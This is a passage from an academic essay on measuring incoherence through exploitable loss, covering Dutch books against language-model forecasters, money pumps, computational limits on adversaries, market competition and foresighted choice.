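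Coherence doesn't require accuracy, so sure loss is not simply a more sensitive measure of forecasting skill. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent on any list of events. Next-day returns are also very hard to predict, which probably keeps the models' accuracy scores close together whatever their abilities.

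The experiment also shows how much the score depends on the list of bets. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks, first separately and then also about the sixteen joint events, such as stock A landing in the lowest range while stock B lands in the highest. Pooling the separate questions gave exactly the larger of the two stocks' scores, which is an example of Staffel's swamping. Adding the joint events raised the loss by a further 0.0024, more than the model's whole score in the original test. Joint questions spanning up to four days also raised the loss.

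Some rise was to be expected, since a longer list can't lower the score. So Andrews and Sarkar ran another comparison in which every list had eight events, four about a single stock or day and four joint ones. On some lists, the joint events covered every way one of the single events could happen, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. On the other lists, the joint events were scattered. The connected lists produced higher losses, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. Matching the number of questions is therefore not enough to make two tests comparable, because the logical relations between the questions also affect the score.

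### How one asks

The score can change even when the list of events stays the same, because a language model's answers vary with the wording of the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast. In one version the person mentioned having drunk coffee that morning, and in another that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of the seven notes increased the sure loss significantly, some about tenfold. The largest increases came from a remark that the person was feeling really optimistic, and from one that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70 per cent.

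A likely explanation is that the same note accompanied every question. If a mention of 70 per cent raises the answer to "will the return fall in this range?", it may also raise the answer to "will it fall outside this range?", and then the two probabilities add up to more than 1. Andrews and Sarkar grant that an optimistic remark might carry some information about the stock, but real information should raise one answer and lower the other.

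Relevant material had mixed effects. A table showing how often past returns had fallen in each range made GPT-OSS-120B more coherent, but instructing the model to count them itself made it much less coherent. Naming the company reduced coherence slightly, and a news headline reduced it more. Chance variation explains little of this, because 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical across five runs.

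Asking about all fourteen events in one prompt reduced the loss the most, almost to what rounding would produce. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found the same pattern with different questions. It tested three models on thirty sets of related forecasts about politics, technology and other public events. When each question went to a separate chat, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every model and rule of probability. Within a single conversation, the share fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in thirty for Gemma 4. An agent is therefore far more exploitable when an adversary can open many chats than when the adversary must ask everything at once. It isn't obvious which format reveals the model's credences, or whether it has any that stay fixed from one chat to the next.

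### Testing one relation at a time

The yes-or-no test in *From Prompts to Posteriors* has no divisor, so it avoids the reversals above. However, it gives the same result for a discrepancy of one percentage point as for one of fifty, and it depends on the list of events as much as a graded score does.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wanted a graded score that would tolerate noise. They argue that a model shouldn't be discarded for giving a candidate 48 per cent on one run and 50 per cent on the next. They have the forecaster post prices that move as the adversary trades, instead of capping the stakes. An adversary who moves the price of a claim from p to q gains log q − log p if the claim is true and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it is false. Against the rain agent, the adversary moves both prices from 0.6 to 0.5, losing 0.182 on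 the true claim and gaining 0.223 on the false one, for a sure profit of 0.041.

Because the price moves against the adversary, this rule limits the profit without any cap on stakes. It also penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily, which can reverse a ranking again. Take an agent with credence 0.89 in a claim and 0.01 in its opposite. These sum to 0.9, which misses 1 by half as much as the rain agent's credences do, so the agent scores half as much whether one divides by the sum of the stakes or by the largest stake. Under the moving prices it scores 0.057, more than the rain agent's 0.041. One argument for this is that credence 0.89 in a claim means odds of about 8 to 1, while credence 0.01 in its opposite means odds of 99 to 1. But someone who wanted to know how far the agent's credences were from summing to 1 would prefer the simpler scores.

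Paleka and colleagues apply this score to ten kinds of logical relation, one small group of questions at a time. One check requires the probabilities of a claim and its negation to add up to 1. Another, for conditional probabilities, requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of both. Such checks can miss a Dutch book that involves more questions than each check covers. Suppose that at most one of three candidates can win, and an agent gives each of them a probability of 0.5. Any two of these credences are coherent together, but an adversary can exploit all three by selling the agent a ticket on each candidate for $0.50 that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The adversary takes in $1.50 and pays out at most $1. Andrews and Sarkar avoid the problem by searching for the best combination of bets on the whole list of questions at once.

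The choice of checks also affects how closely the scores track accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on two sets of questions, the first from forecasting sites and the second generated from news articles. They compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. For the conditional check, the correlation was 0.92 on the first set and 0.71 on the second, so less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. For the negation check, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where less consistent forecasters tended to be slightly more accurate. Averaging all ten checks gave correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to stronger models being better at both tasks.

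Some checks are easier to pass than others. A forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every question passes seven of the ten, including negation, without knowing anything. It fails the two checks on conditional probabilities because they involve multiplying probabilities, and 50 per cent of 50 per cent is 25 per cent, where the forecaster still answers 50. Those two checks had the strongest correlations with accuracy overall.

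Paleka and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent by replacing them with the prices an adversary would move them to, using a few of the checks. The new forecasts were more consistent on those checks, but they were not reliably more consistent on the others or reliably more accurate. A developer who knows which bets the test will include can therefore lower the score without making the agent much more coherent in general.

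### Infinitely many bets

The score also depends on how many bets are offered. Suppose someone is about to pick a positive whole number, and an agent has credence 0 in each particular number but credence 1 that some number will be picked. Its credences obey the ordinary addition rule but break countable additivity, the version of the rule that covers infinitely many claims. Only an infinite set of bets can exploit this agent, and Lopez-Wild describes one in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*. The agent pays $1 for a ticket that returns $1 if any number is picked. It also gives away a $1 ticket on each number, since it values each of those tickets at $0. Whichever number is picked, the agent gets $1 back from its own ticket but owes $1 on the ticket for that number, so it loses $1 overall.

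Here, dividing by the largest stake, $1, gives the agent a score of 1, while dividing by the sum of the stakes, which is infinite, gives zero. The adversary can't raise the second score by varying the stakes, because an even spread of probability over the first million numbers is coherent and differs from the agent's credence in any number by at most a millionth.

One might conclude that the adversary should have infinitely many bets of any size. But then coherent agents are exploitable as well. The philosopher Vann McGee found a series of bets on a fair coin that shows this:

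- The first bet loses £1 if the first toss is heads and wins £3 if it is tails.
- The second loses £4 if tails first comes up on the first toss and wins £12 if it first comes up on the second.
- The third loses £12 if tails first comes up on the second toss and wins £32 if it first comes up on the third, and so on.

Each bet is worth £1 on average, so a coherent agent wants every one of them. Yet if it takes them all, it loses £1 however the coin lands. If the first toss is tails, it wins £3 and loses £4. If tails first comes up later, it loses £1 on the first bet, then wins a later bet and loses the same amount on the next. If tails never comes up, it loses only the £1 from the first bet. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew concluded that being exploitable by infinitely many bets doesn't show that an agent is irrational.

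Lopez-Wild replies that the problem is the kind of bets, not their number. In McGee's series, the expected winnings from the first n bets are £n, which grows without limit, while the whole series is worth minus £1. Lopez-Wild would allow an infinite set of bets only if the expected value of the first n bets approaches the expected value of the whole set. Under that rule, the agent with the whole numbers is exploitable and the agent with the fair coin is not. The restriction is sensible, since McGee's bets would require unlimited sums to change hands. But whether an agent with credence 0 in every number is fully coherent or exploitable then depends on which bets the theorist allows.

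### Bets that guarantee a gain

The rain agent gains 20 cents if the adversary buys the two tickets instead of selling them. In any Dutch book, reversing all the bets at the agent's own prices turns the sure loss into an equal sure gain. Hájek used this to parody the Dutch book argument with a "Czech Book" argument, on which if a possible sure loss is a reason to obey the probability axioms, a possible sure gain should be an equally good reason to break them.

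Hájek's own reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to assume that agents accept better-than-fair bets as well as exactly fair ones. This breaks the symmetry, because coherent agents can then have sure gains too. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would buy both rain tickets at 40 cents each and gain 20 cents whatever the weather. Coherent agents still cannot suffer a sure loss on any finite set of bets, by the same reasoning as in the converse theorem. So incoherence exposes an agent to sure losses and isn't necessary for sure gains.

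Other replies put the agent in a situation where losses are harder to avoid. Jackson and Pargetter imagined an agent who has to post prices and let an opponent choose the size and direction of the bets. But the opponent could choose the direction that gives the agent money, and an agent who expected this would do well to post incoherent prices. One answer is that an opponent trying to maximize profit would give the agent a sure gain only by mistake, but this depends on the opponent's motives and skill.

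Hájek's reply shows that sure losses are a special problem for incoherent agents, but not that the size of the possible loss predicts how much an agent will lose. If traders tossed a coin to decide whether to buy both tickets from the rain agent or sell both to it at its posted prices, the agent would break even on average, and its score would still be 0.1.

### Choosing the bets before the test

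The best defence of exploitable loss is to admit that it depends on the bets offered, and to fix those bets, the divisor and the wording before testing anyone. An exam mark also depends on the questions, but it can still be used to compare students who sat the same paper. Andrews and Sarkar's ranking of the fifteen models is informative in this sense, although they caution that they have not shown the order would stay the same under a different way of asking. To stop developers from preparing for particular bets, a tester could draw the checks at random, a method Paleka and colleagues suggest for training.

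A fixed list still counts every bet on it as equally available. One can instead weight the bets by how likely the agent is to be offered them, which is close to an idea in Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, a paper about how well credences guide action. In the example of the ten cities, suppose a bookmaker picks one city and sells the agent $1 tickets on rain and no rain there. The agent with ten small errors loses 4 cents whichever city comes up. The agent with one large error loses 20 cents if the city is Paris and nothing otherwise. Its average loss is 2 cents if all ten cities are equally likely, which makes it the less exploitable agent, but 10 cents if Paris comes up half the time, which makes it the more exploitable one. The two agents' average losses are equal when Paris comes up one time in five.

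This settles which divisor to use for anyone who knows which bets will be offered, but it makes the score depend partly on the agent's surroundings. If the bookmaker started offering different bets, the ranking of the two agents could change even if neither agent changed its mind about anything.

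## How the score depends on the adversary

Even on a fixed list of bets, an agent's loss depends on who is betting against it. To exploit the agent, the adversary has to know what the agent thinks and work out which offers to make. It can still fail if other traders offer the agent better terms. Most measures of exploitable loss assume an adversary that faces none of these obstacles.

### What the adversary knows

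An adversary that doesn't know the agent's credences can't tell which tickets to buy and which to sell. But an adversary that knows the credences and also knows more than the agent about the world can profit from almost any agent. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, and the adversary knows that it will rain. The adversary buys a $1 ticket on rain from the agent for 50 cents and sells the agent a $1 ticket on no rain for 50 cents. It makes $1, even though the agent's credences are coherent.

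The same adversary, who knows that it will rain, might make less from an incoherent agent. For example, an adversary who knows nothing about the weather could take 20 cents from an agent with credence 0.9 in rain and 0.3 in no rain. The adversary who knows that it will rain makes 40 cents from this agent, 10 by buying the rain ticket and 30 by selling the no-rain ticket. The agent still loses less than the coherent one because its credences are closer to the truth.

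A measure of incoherence therefore has to exclude the adversary's superior information. Andrews and Sarkar's linear program does this by counting only the adversary's profit in its worst possible world. Knowing that it will rain doesn't help the adversary, because its bets have to win in dry worlds too. The coherent agent scores zero, and the incoherent one scores 0.1 per dollar of total stake. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) also uses this worst-case definition, and proposes resistance to Dutch books as a test of whether a language model understands what it says.

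Under this rule, ignorance of mathematics counts toward the score but ignorance about the weather doesn't. It rains in some possible worlds and not in others, while a given digit of π is the same in all of them. An adversary who has computed a remote digit can therefore take a sure profit from an agent who hasn't, and all of that profit counts toward the score. To the agent, this loss looks much like losing a bet on the weather, since in both cases the adversary found out something the agent didn't know.

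A trader also needs foresight to exploit a shopper. In the two-good example, the trader buys the bundle (2,1) in the first period to sell it in the second, so the trader must know the second period's prices and what the shopper will buy. A trader who guessed wrong would be left with the goods. The trader may also need credit, since pumping the festive shopper means losing $2 before making $4. Echenique and colleagues compute their index from complete records, as if the trader had known every purchase in advance. They call this trader a fictional character and take no position on whether real traders drive inconsistent consumers out of the market. That is reasonable, but the index therefore measures what a trader with perfect foresight could have taken, which may be far more than any real trader could have.

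An adversary can also profit from knowing how an agent reacts to wording. Dragonevskiy imagines a language model trained on the work of two authors, one who always asserts a certain claim and one who always denies it. Each has a typical style but sometimes writes in the other's, so the author who asserts the claim wrote 60 per cent of the text in the first style and 40 per cent of the text in the second. A model that has learned this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.6 when a question is in the first style and 0.4 when it is in the second. The adversary can use the second style to buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 40 cents, then use the first style to sell it back for 60 cents, gaining 20 cents whether or not the claim is true.

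It is hard to say what the model did wrong. In the training text, style was evidence about who was writing. It stops being evidence when the adversary picks the style, but the model would need information about the adversary to detect this. Dragonevskiy describes the problem as a mismatch between what the training rewards and what users need, rather than an error in the model's reasoning.

### Searching for cycles

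An adversary who knows all of a shopper's purchases still has to work out which cycle to use. Echenique and colleagues had 26 observations for each household. A cycle can include any k of these purchases, from two to all 26, in (k − 1)! different orders. That makes about 4.39 × 10²⁵ possible cycles per household, and a computer checking a billion of them a second would need more than a billion years to check them all.

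Finding out whether a shopper's purchases contain any cycle is easy, and economists have had fast methods for it since the 1980s. Measuring the severity can be much harder, depending on which number one wants. Echenique and colleagues summarise a household's cycles by their mean or median. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: a Comment*, Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) proved that both are hard to compute. More precisely, they are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for either would also give a fast method for a huge class of problems for which nobody has one. ("Fast" here means that the running time grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem.)

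Smeulders and colleagues also showed that the largest and smallest index among the cycles can be found quickly. The largest is easier to compute than the mean partly because the index is a share of spending. If two cycles meet at a purchase, joining them gives a share between their separate shares, which never exceeds the larger one. A search for the largest index can therefore build cycles link by link without keeping track of every purchase it has already visited. This shortcut doesn't work for the mean, because every cycle contributes to it.

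The constrained pump that Lanier and colleagues prefer, in which the trader may not lose money in any round, is also easy to compute. It is the answer to a linear program. Give every bundle an unknown value in dollars and every period an unknown allowance for waste. Whenever the shopper could have afforded bundle B in the period when they bought bundle A, the program requires that:

*value of B ≤ value of A + (cost of B − cost of A, at that period's prices) + that period's allowance.*

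The smallest total allowance that satisfies all these conditions equals the pump. In each period of the two-good example, the other bundle would have cost $1 less than the one the shopper bought. Under the first condition, the second bundle can therefore be worth at most the value of the first, minus $1, plus the first period's allowance. The second condition sets the same limit with the bundles reversed and the second period's allowance. Adding the two conditions shows that the allowances must total at least $2. For 26 purchases, the program has 52 unknowns and at most 650 conditions, which an ordinary computer can handle immediately.

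So the choice of statistic affects more than convenience. A trader wants the most profitable plan, not the average cycle. The mean is hard to compute because it includes enormous numbers of cycles that no trader would bother to exploit, so this difficulty doesn't protect the shopper.

Some measures that have nothing to do with traders are also NP-hard to compute. In *Note on the goodness-of-fit measure for GARP; NP-hardness of minimum cost index*, Shiozawa proved this for the minimum cost index, which is the lowest cost of removing enough revealed preferences to leave no cycles. Boodaghians (2016) proved it for another measure of approximate rationality, except when there are only two goods.

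### Searching for Dutch books

Incoherent credences can be hard to exploit because it can be hard to find out whether a set of bets guarantees a loss. Suppose a host is certain of a thousand claims about which of 300 people will come to a party, each of the form "either Ann will come, or Bob won't, or Carol will". The host is coherent if some guest list makes all the claims true. Otherwise, an adversary can charge the host $1 per claim for tickets that each pay $1 if the claim is true, and at most 999 of them will pay.

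To know that this works, the adversary has to know that none of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible guest lists makes every claim true. Deciding whether any list does is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem that is hard in the sense above. Checking a set of credences for coherence is at least as hard in general, because the host's problem is a special case of it. Dragonevskiy cites proofs from 1988 and 1991 that checking coherence is NP-complete, which means it is NP-hard and a "yes" answer always has a short proof. A coherent host could prove their coherence by producing one guest list that makes every claim true. An adversary may have no comparably short proof that the host is incoherent, and could even hold a winning set of bets without being able to tell that it wins.

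In response, Dragonevskiy ranks adversaries by how many claims they can combine. An adversary at level 2 can bet on a claim and its negation, or on one claim in two wordings. At level 3 it can also exploit a mistake about "and", or a failure to draw a conclusion from two premises. Higher levels involve longer chains of reasoning. At each level, the adversary may use only groups of claims connected by a rule of inference from a fixed list. Each group has a distance between the agent's credences and the nearest coherent ones, and the largest of these distances is the adversary's best profit per dollar of total stake. As with Paleka and colleagues' checks, errors that appear only in larger groups of claims do not affect the score.

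For example, suppose that at most one of ten candidates can win an election, and an agent gives each of them a probability of 0.25. An adversary who can combine only four claims takes in $1 for four tickets and may have to pay out $1, so it has no sure profit. With five claims it takes in $1.25 and makes at least 25 cents. Compare an agent whose only mistake is to have credence 0.52 in rain and 0.52 in no rain:

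| Claims the adversary can combine | Score of the election agent | Score of the rain agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 or 4 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Changing only the adversary's reach reverses which of the two agents is more exploitable. The rain agent is more exploitable than the other agent against a weak adversary, but far less exploitable against a strong one.

For any fixed level, the work grows only as a power of the number of claims, but still quickly. A thousand claims contain about half a million pairs, 166 million triples and 8 trillion groups of five. Dragonevskiy's conclusion that any agent with limited computing power, human or machine, can be coherent only up to some level doesn't follow, because being coherent can be much easier than checking whether someone else is. The host could imagine one definite guest list, give credence 1 to every claim that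 is true on it and 0 to the rest, and be coherent about any number of claims with hardly any effort, but would then be absurdly overconfident. Similarly, in Dragonevskiy's own experiments, a model trained against such adversaries scored close to zero partly by becoming almost certain of most of its answers. It is hard to be coherent while also giving the evidence its proper weight.

### Traders with limited time

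*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) limits the adversary's running time instead of the number of claims. Its agent posts daily prices for claims of logic and mathematics, while a slow but reliable process gradually settles the bets by proving theorems. A trader is any program that can work out each day's trades quickly. It exploits the agent if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The agent meets the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits it, and the paper proves that a computer program can meet this criterion.

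The limit on losses matters because, without it, a trader that kept raising its stakes could have unlimited possible gains even against sensible prices. The limit on running time determines which kinds of ignorance an agent can have and still pass. Suppose that every day the agent prices some new claim and its negation at 60 cents each. A simple program can sell it both tickets and make 20 cents a day forever, so the agent fails. It also fails if it keeps giving probability 0.5 to claims that a quick program could settle, such as whether some large number is even. But if no quick program can predict a very remote digit of π better than chance, the agent can give each possible value a probability of one tenth and still pass, even though a trader with a much faster computer could take a great deal of money from it.

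This seems a better place to draw the line than between the weather and mathematics. Nobody thinks it irrational to be unsure of the trillionth digit of π, but we would wonder about someone unsure whether 7,000,001 is even. However, the criterion applies to an endless series of days. An agent can make terrible mistakes on any finite number of them and still pass, since no trader can make unlimited gains in a finite time. The criterion therefore can't score the agent's prices today, or rank two language models that have each answered a few hundred questions.

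### When traders compete

An adversary who knows everything and can compute anything still has to get the agent to accept its offers. In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) imagines someone who thinks eating an apple will save their life and would pay $10 million for one. The mistake costs them nothing, because apples sell at the same price to everyone. If they think only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows this, the mistake will be expensive.

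Laibson gives a worked example with a person who has 3 units of consumption today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. Each day's consumption has logarithmic utility, and on any given day the person counts later days at half weight. Today they therefore care equally about tomorrow and the day after, and they don't foresee that when tomorrow comes they will care twice as much about that day as about the next.

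| Consumption on the three days | One monopolist | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After today's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After tomorrow's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The monopolist makes offers that are only just good enough to accept. Today it charges a fee to even out the person's units across the last two days, and tomorrow it charges another to undo most of that. The person ends up with less on every day, losing about a third of a unit out of six. Competing traders bid the price down until a unit on one day trades for exactly a unit on another. The person still changes their mind, but ends up with the same units on each day as at the start.

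Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved the general result that nobody in a competitive equilibrium makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they had. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, set out the assumptions for three periods. Everyone knows the prices in advance, and they don't change later. A person's utility is the sum of a separate term for each period's consumption, and each term rises with consumption at a decreasing rate. Within these limits, tastes may change in any way between periods, and people may be wrong about what they will do later.

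The proof uses the fact that, at fixed prices, every trade swaps goods of equal market value, so trading cannot reduce the total value of what someone owns. A person who ended up with less in one period and no more in any other would own less in total, which could happen only if they threw wealth away. Nobody would want to do this when the terms are separate, because a person with more to spend tomorrow will then consume more in both remaining periods, and today's self has no reason to make tomorrow's self poorer.

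If utility doesn't have a separate term for each period, today's self might have a reason to destroy some of its wealth. In Laibson and Yariv's counterexample, as Selden and Wei retell it, the agent at first cares only about consumption in the third period. In the second period its utility becomes ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are consumption in the three periods and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is one half, every price is 1, and the agent's total wealth is 1. If it keeps all its wealth until the second period, it will spend everything then and have nothing left for the third. If it destroys half first, it will save all of the remaining half for the third period. So an agent that foresees its own change of taste does best, by its first-period preferences, to destroy half its wealth. Laibson and Yariv found equilibrium prices at which an agent of this kind suffers such a loss.

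Small trading costs also weaken the result. In the competitive column above, the person makes two trades and returns to the starting point, so any fee would leave them worse off for certain. Someone who foresaw the second trade wouldn't make the first. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that with transaction costs, Dutch books are plausible only when people misjudge their own future behaviour.

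A person can avoid a sure loss and still do badly. In another of Laibson's examples, the person starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of consumption on three successive days and trades in a competitive market to 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, and consumption on the first day has gone up, so this is no Dutch book. Yet the new plan is worse by the preferences the person has on each of the three days. An adversary in this market could take nothing from them, just as it could take nothing from someone whose tastes never changed. Laibson and Yariv point out that the absence of Dutch books doesn't distinguish standard preferences from non-standard ones.

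### Exploitation that competition does not remove

Laibson and Yariv's consumers always choose what they take to be best at prices they know. The agents in Rubinstein and Spiegler's *Money Pumps in the Market* (2008) follow a cruder rule. Each agent looks at one person who has already bought a lottery, and buys it if that person's experience was good. Suppose a lottery has a 60 per cent chance of winning $10 and a 40 per cent chance of losing $20. A buyer loses $2 on average, but six in ten of these agents will look at a winner and buy.

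Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008) showed that this kind of exploitation can survive in a market, as speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. *Money pumps in the market*, a 2006 version, adds that the market limits how large the exploitation can be. These results don't contradict Laibson and Yariv, because the agents and the losses are different. The lottery buyer might win $10, so a score based on sure losses would miss the harm.

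Prices that buyers don't know can have a similar effect. Laibson found a printer on sale for $29.99 that would use $2,400 of ink over four years at the recommended 500 pages a month. In a survey he cites, 3 per cent of printer buyers said they knew the ink cost per page when they bought. Gabaix and Laibson (2006) explain why an honest competitor may not win these customers over.

Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to run, and half of customers pay $60 a year in fees they didn't expect. Competition then pushes the advertised price down to $70. A rival bank could charge $100 with no surprise fees and warn everyone about the fees elsewhere. But a customer who hears the warning does better to stay at the old bank for $70 and make a small effort to avoid the fees. So the rival gains nothing by warning people, and the fees survive even though neither bank makes a profit overall.

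### Assuming the strongest adversary

A simple defence of exploitable loss is to assume the most powerful adversary possible. If that adversary could take at most 10 cents per dollar staked from an agent, no real opponent can take more, however well it computes and however little competition it faces. A regulator or a cautious developer might reasonably want such a limit.

The defence is right about sure losses, because a stronger adversary can always place the same bets as a weaker one. This is why the scores in Dragonevskiy's ranking never fall from one level to the next. But the defence is wrong about losses in general. The adversary who knew that it would rain took $1 from an agent whose exploitable loss was zero. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe from better-informed opponents or misleading prices.

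For large sets of claims, the upper limit may also be too hard to calculate. Testers then use a weaker adversary, whose profit is only a lower limit on the exploitable loss.

The identity between loss and distance lets a tester bound an agent's exploitability without solving the hard problem exactly. For any coherent set of credences, the largest gap between those credences and the agent's is an upper limit on the loss per dollar of total stake. In the election example, comparing the agent with someone who gives each candidate a probability of 0.1 shows that nobody can take more than 0.15 per dollar. A tester can therefore report a lower limit from the best Dutch book found so far and an upper limit from the closest coherent credences found so far. If the two are close, the tester knows roughly how exploitable the agent is.

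But an upper limit is a poor way to compare agents, because the danger each one faces depends on what its adversaries can do. The election agent's limit is 0.15 and the rain agent's is 0.02, yet an adversary who can combine only four claims will make money from the rain agent and none from the election agent.

If the aim is to measure irrationality rather than danger, there is a better argument for using the strongest adversary. Its profit depends only on how far the agent's credences are from coherent ones, and not on the opponent's abilities. But the score then penalizes the agent for missing any logical consequence of its beliefs, however hard it is to find. Suppose that the host's thousand claims about the party cannot all be true, but that any few of them can, and that no computer could discover the conflict in a human lifetime. With $1 tickets, the strongest adversary makes at least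 $1 from the host, but only 20 cents from the agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Divided by the largest stake, the host's loss is at least five times as large, although the other agent's mistake is obvious. If the adversary could check only a few claims at a time, the other agent would score worse than the host.

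## Incoherence that cannot be exploited, and exploitable agents that are not irrational

Even the strongest adversary can only offer bets and trades, which the agent can refuse. The agents described so far mostly accept any offer that looks good on its own. An agent that chooses differently can have inconsistent beliefs or preferences and lose nothing. Conversely, some people would be certain to lose even though it is hard to find anything wrong with how they think.

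### Seeing the trades coming

In 1986, the philosopher Frederic Schick objected to the money pump on the grounds that someone with cyclic preferences can stop trading if they see where the trades are heading. Such a person "need not act as if he wore blinders", a line Rabinowicz quotes in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000).

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, work through the standard case. An agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It would still prefer A to B if A came with a small charge, and A− stands for A with that charge. The agent owns A. An adversary will offer it C for A, then B for C, then A− for B, and will leave as soon as it refuses. The agent knows all this in advance, since otherwise the loss might only show that the adversary was better informed. It works out its choices from the end:

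- If it held B, it would accept A−, which it prefers to B.
- If it held C, accepting B would therefore lead to A−. It prefers C to A−, so it would keep C.
- It now holds A, and accepting C means keeping C. It prefers C to A, so it accepts.

An agent that reasons by backward induction makes one free trade and stops. Its preferences are still cyclic, but this adversary gains nothing from them.

Foresight can also lead an agent to refuse a gain. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz, 2001) describes an agent with the same cycle that is offered three free swaps in sequence: A for B, B for C, and C for A+, which is A plus some money. The agent prefers C even to A+, so it would refuse the last swap. It foresees this and treats the second swap as a choice between B and C. Since it prefers B, it would refuse that swap too. The first swap is then a choice between A and B, and it keeps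 A because it prefers A to B. A measure of sure loss scores this agent zero because it loses nothing, even though its cyclic preferences lead it to turn down free money.

### Pumps that catch foresighted agents

Rabinowicz found that an adversary can beat backward induction by being persistent. In the pump of 2000, there are three rounds of offers. If the agent refuses a trade, the adversary offers the same trade again in the next round. In the last round the agent will accept whatever comes, because every trade on offer is one it likes. So refusing earlier only leaves it one step behind:

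| Choice in the first round | What the agent expects to end up with |
|---|---|
| Accept C for A | A−, after accepting B and then A− |
| Refuse | B, after accepting C and then B |

The agent prefers A− to B, so it accepts at once, goes round the whole cycle and pays for what it already had.

This argument relies on the disputed assumption that the agent would still expect to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. By the agent's own reasoning, refusing in the first round would be irrational. If it refused anyway, it would have some reason to doubt that it would choose well in the remaining rounds, so it could no longer be confident in its prediction that it would end up with B. But it used that prediction to decide against refusing.

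Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the problem with the Upfront Money Pump. The agent again owns A. The adversary first offers to let it keep A for a small charge (A−). If the agent refuses, the adversary offers B for A, and if it refuses that, C for A. Accepting any offer ends the game. The agent would take C at the last offer, so at the second offer it would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. Its first choice is therefore between A− and B, and it pays the charge.

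Here the agent needs to trust itself only after rational choices. Suppose that refusing to pay the charge were rational. The agent would then still trust itself when the adversary offered B. If refusing B were also rational, the agent would expect to end up with C. But it prefers B to C, so refusing B cannot be rational, and the agent would take B. Since it prefers A− to B, refusing to pay the charge cannot have been rational either.

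Other kinds of incoherence are open to a similar attack. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) give a money pump against people who dislike ambiguity, such as those who would rather bet on an urn they know is half red than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. Their argument also does not assume that agents expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice.

The upfront pump also shows that the size of a loss can reveal little about an agent's irrationality. Suppose the agent would always pay one cent more to have A instead of B, B instead of C, or C instead of A, however much it was already paying. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the list of offers. The adversary starts by offering A for $1,000,000.02, then B for a cent less, then C for a cent less again, and so on down to C for one cent. At every point the agent prefers the current offer to the next one, so it pays over a million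 dollars straight away to keep what it owns. A list of three offers would have cost it three cents. The larger loss requires a list of about a hundred million offers, nearly all of which the adversary never has to make, but the agent's preferences are the same in both cases.

### The same preferences with different ways of choosing

The upfront pump is designed for agents that look ahead, and it works only on them. An agent that doesn't look ahead refuses to pay for A because it already has A, and it refuses B because it prefers A. It then accepts C, which it prefers to A.

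Resolute choice, defended by the philosopher Edward McClennen, also escapes all three pumps. A resolute agent picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, so one with cyclic preferences has to choose between A, A−, B and C all at once. Some agents cannot do this, because whatever they pick, they prefer something else. Others have a preference between any two of A, B and C but can regard them as equally good picks when all are available. Rabinowicz calls such cycles benign. As long as the agent never picks A− when it could have A, it will not adopt a plan that ends with paying for A.

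| How the agent chooses | Standard pump | Repeated offers | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each offer on its own | Pays for A | Pays for A | Gets C for free |
| Reasons backward | Gets C for free | Pays for A | Pays for A |
| Sticks to a plan | No loss | No loss | No loss |

All three agents have the same preferences. The offers determine which of the first two is more exploitable, and the third isn't exploitable. So a score based on sure loss measures an agent's preferences and its way of choosing together, and is a poor measure of the preferences alone.

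One could reply that resolute choice is itself irrational, because it may require the agent to turn down a trade that it wants at the time. Gustafsson counts resoluteness among the objections to be rebutted. Rabinowicz doesn't think rationality requires agents to be resolute, but argued in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995) that an agent can use foresight and still stick to a plan if its preferences adjust to the plan it has chosen. Even if resolute agents are irrational for turning down such trades, their fault is something other than losing money.

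### Incoherent credences that escape the Dutch book

An agent also needs a rule for choosing based on its credences. Hedden (2013), in *Incoherence without Exploitability*, rejects the usual rule that an agent with credence 0.6 in a claim will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true. In Hedden's view, an agent should instead multiply the net value of each possible result by its credence in that result, add up the products, and choose the option with the highest total. This rule gives the same prices as the usual one for coherent agents, but often gives different prices for incoherent agents.

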